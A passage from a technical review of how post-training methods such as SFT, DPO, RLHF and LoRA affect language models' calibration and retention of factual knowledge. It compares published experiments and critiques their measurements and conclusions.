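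Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found the reverse when they compared three versions of Mistral 7B in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. The pretrained and SFT versions were fairly well calibrated, but the version with DPO on top of SFT was significantly miscalibrated. They measured the model's confidence by sampling 50 answers to each question, grouping those with the same meaning, and taking the largest group's share of the answers. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%.

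The two studies differ in several ways that could account for this:

- **Starting point.** The Alpaca model was already overconfident before RLHF began, while the SFT version of Mistral was not. In the Olmo 3 study of variety, DPO likewise removed little from a model that SFT had already narrowed.
- **Method.** Zhu's group trained with LoRA during RLHF, and in their own SFT experiments LoRA kept calibration error down. The small effect may be due to the adapter.
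- **Reading of confidence.** The probability of one token and the agreement among 50 full answers can respond differently to the same training.

The finding that RLHF adds little therefore applies to one modest training run on a model that SFT had already damaged. There is stronger evidence that SFT can do harm, and Vicuna's results are consistent with this.

### Why the loss function matters

Nakkiran and colleagues explain why pretraining should produce calibrated models. Pretraining and SFT both minimize cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct text. Suppose a model gives 70% to an answer that is right 60% of the time, and 30% to the only alternative. Its average loss is $-0.6\log 0.7-0.4\log 0.3$, or about 0.696. Lowering its confidence to 60% would cut the loss to 0.673, while raising it to 95% would increase the loss to 1.229. They prove that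 a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss. They assume that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn, which is plausible but unproved.

If the model instead gets one point for each right answer, its average reward in the same example is 0.52 at 60% confidence, 0.54 at 70% and 0.59 at 95%, so always giving the likelier answer maximizes its reward. Preference training with a small $\beta$ pushes the model in a similar direction. Nothing in the loss protects calibration on other questions, but the theory doesn't imply that such training must ruin it.

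Their results largely fit. In more than 650 tests on models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families, nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with under a billion parameters. Many of the post-trained models were overconfident. Written reasoning also worsened calibration. Pretrained models that reasoned before answering math problems were underconfident, because their most common answer was nearly always right but made up only a weak plurality of their answers. Comparing a chatbot that reasons with a pretrained model that answers directly therefore mixes the effects of post-training and reasoning.

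The harm that Zhu's group saw from SFT can fit this theory, even though SFT also minimizes cross-entropy. Cross-entropy favors calibration on the text a model is learning from. A model trained for several passes over a small, uniform dataset can fit that text closely and become overconfident elsewhere. Guo and colleagues' image classifiers were also trained with cross-entropy, and they lost calibration late in training.

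### One model, three objectives

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared training objectives using the same starting model and data. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small chat model, with SFT, one with DPO, and one with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that here rewarded correct answers. Each copy trained for 1,600 steps on 35,000 examples from the training sets of seven benchmarks.

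For multiple-choice tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all the labels. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared its probabilities for "Yes" and "No". They also report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, which is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. The table shows averages over the seven tasks.

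| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

The paper concludes that reinforcement learning and DPO degrade confidence, but in this experiment both lowered the ECE. This may be because Qwen3's original training had already ended with GRPO and the model was overconfident from the start. Xie and colleagues attribute the improvement to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between accuracy and confidence if confidence stays fixed. That can't be the whole explanation, because on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, DPO reduced accuracy by about one point while ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.172. DPO's lower average AUROC is better evidence of harm, because it means confidence became slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

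Qwen2.5-Math is a better starting point for studies of reinforcement learning. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that GRPO worsened its models' calibration, so that wrong answers were no longer noticeably less likely than right ones.

The DPO run is also a poor stand-in for preference training. The preferred answers were the correct ones from the SFT data. The rejected answers were wrong labels picked at random or, for the math and trivia questions, empty strings. A model can distinguish a correct answer from an empty string without learning anything about human preferences. Human raters usually choose between two plausible replies that may differ in tone or completeness.

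SFT had an unusual advantage because its data came from the same seven benchmarks as the test and included labelled examples of the model judging whether its own answers were right, which is what the test measured. Its ECE of 0.034 shows how well cross-entropy can restore calibration on familiar tasks, but is weak evidence about how the SFT that normally comes before preference training affects calibration.

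### Confidence in words

The studies so far compute confidence from a model's probabilities. Most chatbot users see only text, so they have to ask the model how sure it is. Its reply is also generated text, and training can make that reply more assured without changing the probability of the original answer.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues) found that RLHF tends to make models express too much confidence. It traced this to the reward models, which gave higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, regardless of their quality. Because the training objective causes this overconfidence, restricting the update would help only by making the model learn the reward less well.

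Preference training can also teach calibration, because its effect depends on which answers are labeled as preferred. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer corrects a mismatch between a model's stated confidence and the facts.

DPO can also make a model worse at flagging its own mistakes. In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), a model that checked its own answers flagged 67.8% of its errors before DPO, while two versions trained with DPO flagged 44.7% and 46.3%. The trained versions were more accurate, so their remaining errors may have been harder to spot, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole drop of more than 20 points.

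Stated and computed confidence can disagree in either direction. In some early RLHF chatbots, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, stated confidence was often better calibrated than computed confidence. The chat format also affects confidence. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. A different prompt could remove that part of the problem without any change to the weights.

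### Repairing calibration afterwards

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended for image classifiers, adjusts the probabilities without retraining the model. A language model computes a raw score $z_j$ for each option and converts the scores to probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by one number, $T$:

$$p_j=\frac{\exp(z_j/T)}{\sum_k\exp(z_k/T)}.$$

With $T=2$, a split of 95 to 5 becomes about 81 to 19. The order of the options stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Developers choose $T$ using questions with known answers. They can choose to apply it only when reading off confidence, so that the model's replies do not change. If preference training had only raised all of a model's odds to the same power, one temperature would undo the damage completely.

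Xiao and colleagues compared this with their own repair, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT). They trained each aligned model for five passes over 3,000 exam questions, using cross-entropy on the answer letter alone and a LoRA adapter to save memory. Because CFT changes the weights, they also checked whether the models still wrote answers that people would like. The win rates in the table come from AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 judges a model's replies against those of GPT-4o. "Before" means the aligned model before any repair.

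| Model | ECE before | ECE, temperature | ECE, CFT | Accuracy before | Accuracy, CFT | Win rate before | Win rate, CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 62.3% | 64.1% | 21.4% | 22.6% |
| Vicuna | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 43.4% | 44.8% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Olmo 2 | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 62.1% | 66.1% | 24.2% | 22.9% |
| Mistral | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 63.3% | 65.1% | 26.0% | 26.8% |

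Adjusting a single number removed 42% to 60% of the calibration error, while CFT removed 65% to 88% and the win rates hardly changed. In direct comparisons with the unrepaired models, GPT-4 preferred the CFT version 62% of the time for Olmo 2 and 46% to 52% for the other models.

CFT's lead over temperature scaling in the table depends on the test and on how ECE is computed. On ARC-Challenge, a science test that neither repair had used, temperature scaling had the lower ECE for two of the four models. On the original test, it did better for all four models when the researchers computed the error separately for each answer letter. The ranking can also change with the number of bins. For Olmo 2 on ARC-Challenge, going from ten bins to fourteen lowered temperature scaling's ECE from 0.116 to 0.027 and raised CFT's from 0.023 to 0.057. Both repairs still reduced ECE for every model on both tests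 with every number of bins the researchers used.

Xiao and colleagues define a critical accuracy, the highest accuracy a model can reach with an ECE of zero. Below it, in the "calibratable" regime, a model can be perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. Above it, in the "non-calibratable" regime, some calibration error is unavoidable. They place ordinary aligned models in the calibratable regime because CFT improved both their calibration and their accuracy.

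To reach the second regime, they trained the models to predict the text of the questions as well as the answers, and added a calibration-error penalty to the loss. Tulu's accuracy rose from 62% to 83%, with an ECE of 0.090. The penalty seems to have done little for Tulu's calibration, since without it ECE was 0.088 and accuracy was 90%. It clearly reduced ECE only for Vicuna, from 0.122 to 0.047, but it also lowered Vicuna's accuracy from 83% to 60%.

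It is also doubtful that the boundary between the regimes limits how far calibration can be repaired. A model that is right 83% of the time could attach a confidence of 83% to every answer, which would be uninformative but would bring its ECE to zero without reducing accuracy. The second regime may describe what fine-tuning tends to produce, but it can't rule out correcting the model's confidence afterwards.

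### What a restriction has to beat

Temperature scaling adds no information about which questions a model gets wrong. Because adjusting this single number can remove around half of the calibration error, much of the models' information about their own uncertainty must survive alignment, even though their confidence is inflated. CFT is weaker evidence for this because its 3,000 labelled questions could have taught the models something new.

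Xie and colleagues sorted the untrained Qwen3's answers to CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense, into ten equal groups by confidence. Average confidence rounds to 1.000 in eight of the groups, but accuracy rises from about 70% in the lowest of those eight to 98% in the highest. Ranking the answers by confidence therefore still helps identify which are more likely to be correct, though the confidence values themselves are almost useless to a user.

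They also tried using a model's confidence to decide when it should look up a trivia question before answering. Raising the confidence threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions looked up from 25% to 31% for the untrained model, and from 2% to 84% for the SFT version. When each model looked up about one question in five, accuracy rose by 7.9 points for the untrained model and 8.3 for the SFT version. Better calibration made it possible to control how often the model looked questions up, but only slightly improved the choice of which ones.

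A low ECE after recalibration doesn't always mean that the confidence scores were informative. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) adjusted the confidence that GPT-5-mini states in words. On one dataset, temperature scaling lowered the ECE from 0.329 to 0.136, and Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, lowered it to 0.031. But after Platt scaling, the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, was still 0.235, only slightly below the 0.25 that stating 50% every time would score.

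A fair test of a restricted update would therefore compare it with ordinary preference training followed by temperature scaling, at the same level of preference learning. The restricted update could still do better, because temperature scaling has several limits. On questions with two options, it doesn't change how answers rank by confidence, so it can't repair a loss of AUROC like the one after DPO. It also requires labelled questions similar to the ones users will ask, and a temperature fitted to four answer letters doesn't carry over directly to a page of prose. But a restricted update that only reduced Tulu's ECE from 0.195 to 0.113 would do no better than temperature scaling, which just divides the scores by a constant.

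## Does preference training erase facts, or change how the model answers?

Temperature scaling can correct a model's confidence but can't restore a lost fact. A lower score on a factual test doesn't prove that a fact has been lost. Suppose a pretrained model names Canberra as the capital of Australia, and a grader marks the finished chatbot's reply to the same question wrong. The fact may be erased, so that the weights no longer contain it. It may be hidden, so that the weights contain it but the question no longer brings it out. Or it may be withheld, because the reply expresses uncertainty or takes a form the grader doesn't recognize.

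The difference matters because a restricted update is a remedy for interference, not for caution that raters wanted.

### Telling the three apart

Researchers have several tests for this. Few-shot prompting puts solved examples before the question to show the model what kind of answer the tester wants. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict the answer from the network's internal activations. Testers can also briefly retrain the model on some of the old questions and their answers, then test it on others. Finally, they can count declined answers separately from wrong ones, as OpenAI's SimpleQA test does. The table shows what we would expect in each case.

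| Test | Erased | Hidden | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | Still wrong | Often right | Often right |
| Probing | No trace of the answer | Answer present | Answer present |
| Brief retraining | Still wrong | Right again | Right again |
| Reading the replies | Wrong or declined | Mostly wrong | Declined, or right in another form |

One test is rarely enough to tell whether preference training erased a fact or changed how the model answers. The first three tests don't distinguish hidden facts from withheld ones, and a declined answer doesn't show whether the model still has the fact.

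Some losses after DPO clearly involve the form of the answer. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DPO and two related methods lowered scores on multiple-choice tests of common sense. Some replies gave the text of an option instead of selecting it, and others said "Sorry, I don't know". The paper attributes this to the model forgetting the format of the task. A grader that looks only for the option's letter would mark a reply wrong even if it gave the text of the correct option.

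Evidence from inside the models is similar. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) compared pretrained models with their post-trained versions and found that both store facts in the same places. The direction in the activations that represents truthfulness was also very similar in the two versions, but the direction that represents refusal was different. This suggests that post-training changes whether a model answers more than it changes which facts the model stores. However, a fact can stay in the same place and still become harder to retrieve, and the comparison covers all of post-training, not just the preference stage.

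### Facts that training hides

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) give the clearest evidence that a model can retain knowledge it seems to have almost entirely forgotten. They trained a small model on the birthdays, employers and other details of 100,000 fictional people, and taught it to answer questions about them. Then they trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

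To find out whether the facts were gone, they trained copies of the model for one pass over half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. The halves shared no questions, so the retraining could not have taught the model the test answers. Accuracy was close to 100% for the copy from step 150 and 96% for the copy from the end of training, so nearly all the answers were still recoverable.

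Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how so many facts can disappear at once. Early in training on new facts, each example pushes the network's internal states in roughly the same direction, toward the new answers. The states for the old facts move together, so the differences between them survive, but the new answers outscore the old ones. Smaller changes specific to each fact build up more slowly and cause the lasting damage.

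The researchers tested this on OLMo 2 1B, a small pretrained model, using facts it already answered correctly. After fine-tuning it on new facts, they took the change in each weight matrix and removed its top singular direction, the one that carries the most change. This brought back most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also made the model lose some of the new facts. But once the model had learned part of the new material, the edited version recalled more old facts than an unedited version that was equally accurate on the new ones.

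Sometimes recall recovered during training without any edit. When the new facts were about invented people, recall of the old facts collapsed, recovered as the model learned the new ones, and then slowly declined. When the new facts were about real products, whose names hint at the manufacturer, recall never recovered during training, but the edit still restored most of it. So even if a model fails to recall facts at the end of training, it may still store most of them.

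Limiting an update's rank does not protect against such a shift. In the simplified network that Palit and colleagues analyze, the shared part of the update has rank one, so even the smallest LoRA adapter could represent all of it. Neither study used preference training on its old facts, so they show what can happen to a model's knowledge but not how often preference training causes it.

### How new facts interfere with old ones

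Fine-tuning data often contains facts that the model doesn't know. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on these facts is what damages the model's existing knowledge. They asked Qwen 2.5 1.5B many simple questions, 20 times each, with different solved examples in the prompt. A fact counted as known if the model always answered correctly and unknown if it never did. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on known facts that weren't in the training data.

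The model learned the question format in the first pass or two through the training data, when accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. That accuracy fell to 78% as the model then learned the unknown facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy ended at 96%. The drop in this experiment therefore came from learning new facts rather than from learning to answer in a new format.

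Which weights were updated also made a large difference. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between words, and feed-forward layers, which researchers associate with storing facts. Updating only the feed-forward layers gave the same losses as updating everything. When Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention layers, the model still learned the question format and held-out accuracy stayed at 93%, but it learned just 1% of the unknown facts. This restriction protected old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones, which could suit preference training, since its goal is usually not to teach new facts.

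New facts could cause the damage in at least three ways. Training on unfamiliar facts might teach the model to guess, the model might run out of room to store facts, or new facts might interfere with old ones that have similar internal representations. To separate these, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model which country various fictional places belong to. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the facts in both cases. With a million realistic names, accuracy on held-out facts fell by 39 points from its peak, but with identifiers it never fell by more than 4 points, however many facts the model learned. If guessing or limited room were the main cause, the identifiers should have done similar damage.

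They also mixed the two kinds of name to get intermediate similarities. The table shows the average cosine similarity between the untrained model's representations of the made-up places and of real cities. A value of 1 would mean the representations pointed in the same direction. The last column shows the drop in held-out accuracy after training on 10,000 places.

| Names of the places | Similarity to real cities | Drop in points |
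|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Realistic, two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Realistic, one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 |

A simple model of memory explains the pattern. Suppose a weight matrix $W$ links each subject's representation, its key $k$, to the output direction $u$ of its answer. One training step on a new fact adds $\Delta W=\eta\,(u_{\text{new}}-\bar u)\,k_{\text{new}}^{\top}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u$ is the average output direction of the answers the model currently predicts. When someone asks about an old subject, the output changes by

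$$\Delta W\,k_{\text{old}}=\eta\,(u_{\text{new}}-\bar u)\,(k_{\text{new}}^{\top}k_{\text{old}}).$$

The last factor measures how much the two keys overlap. If they are at right angles, it is zero and the update does not change the old fact. If "Bergadena" and "Milan" have similar keys, teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also shifts its answer for Milan toward Greece. Null-space projection would make this change zero for the keys it protects, but it would also remove most of the training step if $k_{\text{new}}$ overlaps heavily with them.

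The effect was smaller with realistic data. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, the instruction dataset that harmed calibration in the Zhu group's experiments. They compared ordinary SFT with attention-only training and with self-distillation, which adds a KL penalty for moving away from an earlier copy of the model. The second column shows how often a language model judge preferred each model's replies on AlpacaEval.

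| Training | Replies preferred | Held-out facts recalled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Attention only | 47.2% | 86.0% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |

Ordinary SFT ended about 2.6 points below its starting point, a smaller drop than the 15-point fall from the peak in the controlled experiment. Attention-only training and self-distillation ended above the starting point, probably because practice with instructions made known facts easier to recall. Attention-only training lost more than a quarter of SFT's gain in preferred replies, while self-distillation kept all of it. In the controlled experiment, held-out accuracy was between 78% and 84% with LoRA and penalties on weight changes, compared with 91% with self-distillation.

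Each of these losses could include hidden facts as well as erased ones. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that the interference may impair the model's access to a fact without removing the fact. They did not test this by briefly retraining the models on old questions.

### Counting losses one question at a time

These experiments used training data chosen to reveal forgetting. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, measured how much widely used models forget in practice. They compared about 30 models with the versions they were trained from, on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks.

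The researchers counted how many questions went from right to wrong, because an average can hide losses. If a model learns one fact about US presidents and forgets another, its average stays the same. Between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, 8.2% of answers went from right to wrong and 11.0% from wrong to right, after a correction for guessing. The averages alone would have shown only a gain of about three points.

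The correction is needed because a lucky guess can turn into an unlucky one without any loss of knowledge. Suppose a question has $k$ options and a model that doesn't know the answer picks one at random. For every $k-1$ wrong guesses there will be about one lucky one, so the share of lucky answers is $(1-\bar a_{\text{pre}})/(k-1)$, where $\bar a_{\text{pre}}$ is accuracy before training. Harmon and colleagues multiply this by the share of wrong answers after training and subtract the result from the raw share $F$ of answers that went from right to wrong:

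$$F_{\text{true}}=\max\!\Big(F-\frac{(1-\bar a_{\text{pre}})(1-\bar a_{\text{post}})}{k-1},\;0\Big).$$

If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, the correction is $0.2\times0.3/3=0.02$, which reduces a raw figure of 10% to 8%. The paper gives about 6%, which doesn't match its formula.

This correction is probably too small. It treats the questions the model guessed on before training as no harder than average afterwards, but the model probably still doesn't know most of them. Suppose a model scores 80% both times, knows the same facts, and makes new random guesses on the rest. About 5% of its answers will go from right to wrong, but the formula subtracts only 1.3 points, so the model appears to have forgotten 3.7%. The error may be smaller in practice, because models often repeat the same guess. INTELLECT-2, which Harmon and colleagues suspect barely changed in training,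 lost 1.3% and gained 1.4%, and we would expect noise to produce nearly equal figures like these. Losses of a few percent should therefore be interpreted cautiously, especially in weaker models, which guess more.

The next table gives the range of corrected results for each kind of training, averaged over all subjects.

| Training | Models | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on code or math | 5 | 6.4–12.9% | 4.2–6.3% |
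| Instruction tuning | 9 | 6.7–13.0% | 7.4–11.4% |
| Reasoning training, from a base model | 5 | 5.4–21.4% | 6.7–15.4% |
| Reasoning training, from a chat model, little data | 5 | 2.6–7.7% | 5.8–9.1% |
| Reasoning training, from a chat model, much data | 7 | 1.3–28.8% | 1.4–9.7% |

Instruction tuning here means all training between the base model and the released chat version, which for Llama 3.1 includes preference training. Larger models generally forgot less. The gains were largest in mathematics, where 14% to 22% of answers went from wrong to right.

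The paper reports the largest losses from instruction tuning in two categories, Culture and Knowledge, but both names are misleading. Culture consists of a sports-understanding task and a movie-recommendation task. Knowledge includes two sets of general factual questions, but also object counting and questions about short stories. The category that covers history, geography, law and similar subjects is a better guide to factual recall. In the two most widely comparable chat models of their size, the general-purpose Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, answers in this category changed in both directions. With Qwen, 6.6% went from right to wrong and 5.7% from wrong to right. With Llama, the figures were 7.6% and 9.8%. There was almost no net loss, and some of the changes are probably noise.

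Changes in how the models answer explain some of the largest losses. Qwen 2.5 Math Instruct, which lost 21.4%, often ignored the requested format and sometimes produced random text in several languages. Two models trained on code reasoning, which lost 14.9% and 17.7%, tended to put their answers inside Python code or give a number when the question asked for a letter. Few-shot prompts removed much of the apparent forgetting in code-trained base models. Harmon and colleagues warn that their measure can reflect a failure to elicit knowledge the model still has.

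### What the preference stage adds

To isolate the effect of preference training, researchers have to apply it and SFT separately to the same model. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) did this in *CapTrack* with seven Qwen, Llama and Gemma chat models of 4 to 80 billion parameters. They trained each on legal or medical data mixed with general data, using SFT, DPO, or SFT followed by DPO. They then tested the models on 28 benchmarks covering what a model can do, how it behaves by default, and how reliably it follows instructions.

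The results are percentage changes relative to each model's original score, so a fall from 50 to 49 counts as a 2% loss. With the same amount of data, mix of subjects, learning rate and batch size, the average loss was 2.7% for DPO and 12.7% for SFT. These averages cover much more than knowledge. For example, a model scores worse if it writes shorter answers or uses fewer bullet points. In one test, the researchers cut the question off the end of a prompt and counted refusals to answer as a loss. Gemma's score on that test fell by 55% after SFT, which shows a change in behavior but is not evidence that it forgot facts.

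The score for knowledge and skills was largely unchanged after DPO. After SFT it fell by 4.3% for Llama and 11.3% for Gemma, mainly because the models did worse in mathematics and code. Only one of the six benchmarks in this score, PopQA, is a plain test of factual recall, so the models probably lost less factual knowledge after SFT than the drop in the score suggests.

DPO's advantage doesn't seem to come from learning less. In the main experiments, it raised scores on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, by an average of 4.3% across the seven models, compared with 2.3% for SFT. On medical questions, a judge preferred the DPO models' answers to the original models' answers 69% to 89% of the time. It preferred the SFT models' answers to the originals' 9% to 42% of the time.

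DPO did noticeable damage in other languages. Scores on mathematics and reading comprehension in languages such as Bengali, Swahili and Arabic fell by about 9% in the worse cases, and by up to 29% after SFT. Raters comparing legal or medical answers had no reason to want this, so it is a good candidate for interference, and a better place than factual recall to look for a benefit from restricted updates. (The LoRA and merging methods that Thede and colleagues tried reduced the overall losses only by also reducing what the models learned.)

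Running DPO after SFT reversed some of SFT's losses. Llama's instruction-following score was 13.5% below its original level after SFT and 1.7% below it after DPO. Its coverage of the expected content rose from 14.1% below the original level to 4.8% above it. If a second round of training on different data can restore an ability, the first round probably didn't erase it. But Thede and colleagues caution that some of the recovery may be superficial, for example if the model pads its answers.

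Preference training might disturb facts less than SFT for several reasons. SFT increases the probability of everything in an example answer, including facts the model hasn't learned. The DPO loss depends on the difference between two answers, so it does little to teach a fact that appears in both. In RLHF, the model trains on its own answers, which mostly contain what it has already learned. Both methods also limit how far the model moves from its starting point, much as self-distillation does. These explanations are post hoc, since Kaplan's group did not repeat its experiment with preference data.

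CapTrack may understate the loss from a first round of preference training because its models had already been through post-training. If that earlier training hid or erased some facts, the original scores already reflected the loss. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) offers a partial check, using a model that learned new documents through continued pretraining and then went through a preference stage. Its average score on six general benchmarks fell by 0.063 during continued pretraining and by another 0.008 during the preference stage. But half of the training data was general preference data included to prevent forgetting, and the paper doesn't measure how much that helped.

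DPO itself therefore seems to lower a model's scores on factual and general tests by around 1%, which is hard to distinguish from noise. The evidence for RLHF is weaker, because the alignment tax that Ouyang and colleagues observed appeared on tests that don't directly measure factual recall. SFT can lower scores much more, from about 2.6 points with Alpaca to 15 points when half of the examples contain unfamiliar facts. Developers would probably preserve more factual knowledge by changing the SFT stage than by restricting the preference updates that follow it.

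## Do low-rank adapters limit the damage, and at what cost?

Many developers already use LoRA for preference training because it saves memory, and it restricts their updates to a low rank. If a low rank also protected a model's other abilities, they would get that protection without changing their method. The main reason to expect this comes from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024), which studied supervised rather than preference training.

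### Learning and forgetting in supervised training

Biderman and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256 by training Llama 2 7B on code and on mathematics. For each subject, they tried both continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens and SFT on question-answer pairs. They measured learning with HumanEval and a set of grade-school math problems, and forgetting with the average score on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and elementary science.

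The table compares full fine-tuning with LoRA at rank 256, except that LoRA's retention score for SFT on code is from rank 64. The learning scores are each method's best, and some retention scores come from a different point in training.

| Training | Learned, full | Learned, LoRA | Retained, full | Retained, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 26.3% | 22.4% | 54.5% | 61.7% |
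| Code, SFT | 49.7% | 49.8% | 41.4% | 50.9% |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 29.3% | 20.3% | 61.3% | 61.6% |
| Mathematics, SFT | 64.2% | 63.4% | 55.9% | 56.7% |

LoRA forgot much less than full fine-tuning when trained on code, but only slightly less when trained on mathematics. It learned less in continued pretraining and about as much in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but only at high rank. After four passes of SFT on code, LoRA reached 35.8% at rank 16 and 41.7% at rank 64.

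A model that changes less will usually forget less, so it is more useful to compare models that have learned the same amount. In SFT on code, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning's accuracy and forgot less. It also forgot less than full fine-tuning with weight decay or dropout, two standard ways to prevent overfitting. In SFT on mathematics, full fine-tuning had the better tradeoff between learning and forgetting. Biderman and colleagues concluded that the pattern differs too much between datasets to say whether LoRA's tradeoff is fundamentally different from full fine-tuning's.

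"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" also examined how full fine-tuning changes each weight matrix during continued pretraining on code. Accounting for 90% of the change took 10 to 100 times as many directions as a typical LoRA rank, and the number grew as training went on. This could explain why low ranks learned less. But a change can spread over many directions without needing them all, and adding a little random noise to a weight matrix produces a similar spread. The paper didn't repeat the analysis for SFT, which uses far less data and may need fewer directions.

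Preference data has more in common with another dataset in the same study, the Tülu 2 mixture of conversations and general tasks. On that dataset, even low-rank LoRA matched full fine-tuning on chat quality, mathematics and MMLU, and LoRA forgot less after six passes through the data. So LoRA limited learning most on difficult new material, and most preference data isn't of that kind. LoRA may also have less forgetting to prevent in preference training, since DPO did much less damage than SFT in the CapTrack tests.

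### The learning rate

The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and LoRA needs a higher one than full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA's best rates were about ten times higher. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, estimated a factor of 9.8 from tests on 14 Llama and Qwen models, and closer to 15 for very short runs, but had no full explanation for it. If both methods use the same rate, either LoRA's steps are too small or full fine-tuning's are too large. LoRA will then seem to protect old abilities even if its low rank has no effect.

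Biderman and colleagues avoided this mistake by tuning the learning rate for each method. But they chose the rate that gave the most learning, and a different rate might have given a better tradeoff. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, therefore compared the methods at many learning rates and at several points in each run. They trained GPT-2 small on mathematics, code and general instructions, and Llama 2 7B on the mathematics dataset that Biderman's group had used.

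For every LoRA version of GPT-2, they found a fully fine-tuned version that learned at least as much and forgot less. Full fine-tuning also had the better tradeoff with Llama. When they kept only the best learning rate for each method, they reproduced Biderman's result. Lowering the learning rate of full fine-tuning can also make it learn less and forget less.

The result holds when fine-tuning uses the same optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) as pretraining. The evidence against LoRA is weaker on code, where its advantage was clearest. The Llama test used mathematics, where Biderman and colleagues had already found that full fine-tuning did better, and the only evidence against LoRA on code comes from GPT-2 small, a much smaller and older model. Still, a developer who wants less forgetting should probably try a lower learning rate before a lower rank.

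### Low-rank adapters in RLHF

Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, tested LoRA in preference training itself. They trained an SFT LLaMA 7B model with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm of classic RLHF, using rank-8 adapters in the attention layers only. They compared the result with a PPO model released by another group, which had updated all the weights.

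A pool of language models judged each model's replies against those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. To test factuality, the researchers had each model write biographies of 183 people, split each biography into separate claims and measured the share that were correct.

| Model | Win rate | Claims that were correct | Claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, before PPO | 37.0% | 39.7% | 19.3 |
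| PPO, full fine-tuning | 46.7% | 34.5% | 37.1 |
| PPO, LoRA with KL penalty | 47.5% | 39.4% | 26.7 |
| PPO, LoRA without KL penalty | 48.2% | 38.4% | 33.9 |

LoRA with the KL penalty seems to have learned the preferences fully and lost almost no accuracy. The PPO models have similar win rates, so weaker preference learning under LoRA can't explain the difference in accuracy.

Part of the drop in accuracy probably comes from length. PPO made the models write more, and the extra claims in a longer biography cover details they are less likely to get right. Multiplying the last two columns gives roughly 8 correct claims per biography for the SFT model and 13 for the fully trained one. The fully trained model therefore stated more correct facts than the SFT model, along with many more wrong ones, which is only weak evidence that PPO erased anything. However, LoRA without the penalty made nearly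 as many claims as the fully trained model and was still about four points more accurate.

The remaining advantage may not come from the low rank. These adapters left the feed-forward layers unchanged, and Kaplan's group found that updating only the attention layers protected old facts in SFT, with no limit on rank. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer suspect that the advantage comes from freezing most of the weights. They lacked the hardware for full fine-tuning, so they compared their model with a released one that had trained for fewer than half as many steps, and that difference could matter too.

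When the researchers removed the KL penalty, the win rate did not fall, which they read as a sign that LoRA already keeps the model close to its starting point. Their own measurements make this doubtful, because late in training the divergence was six times as large without the penalty as with the standard one. The adapters therefore still allowed the model to move much further. Showing that LoRA makes the penalty unnecessary would also require removing the penalty from full fine-tuning and checking whether the results got worse.

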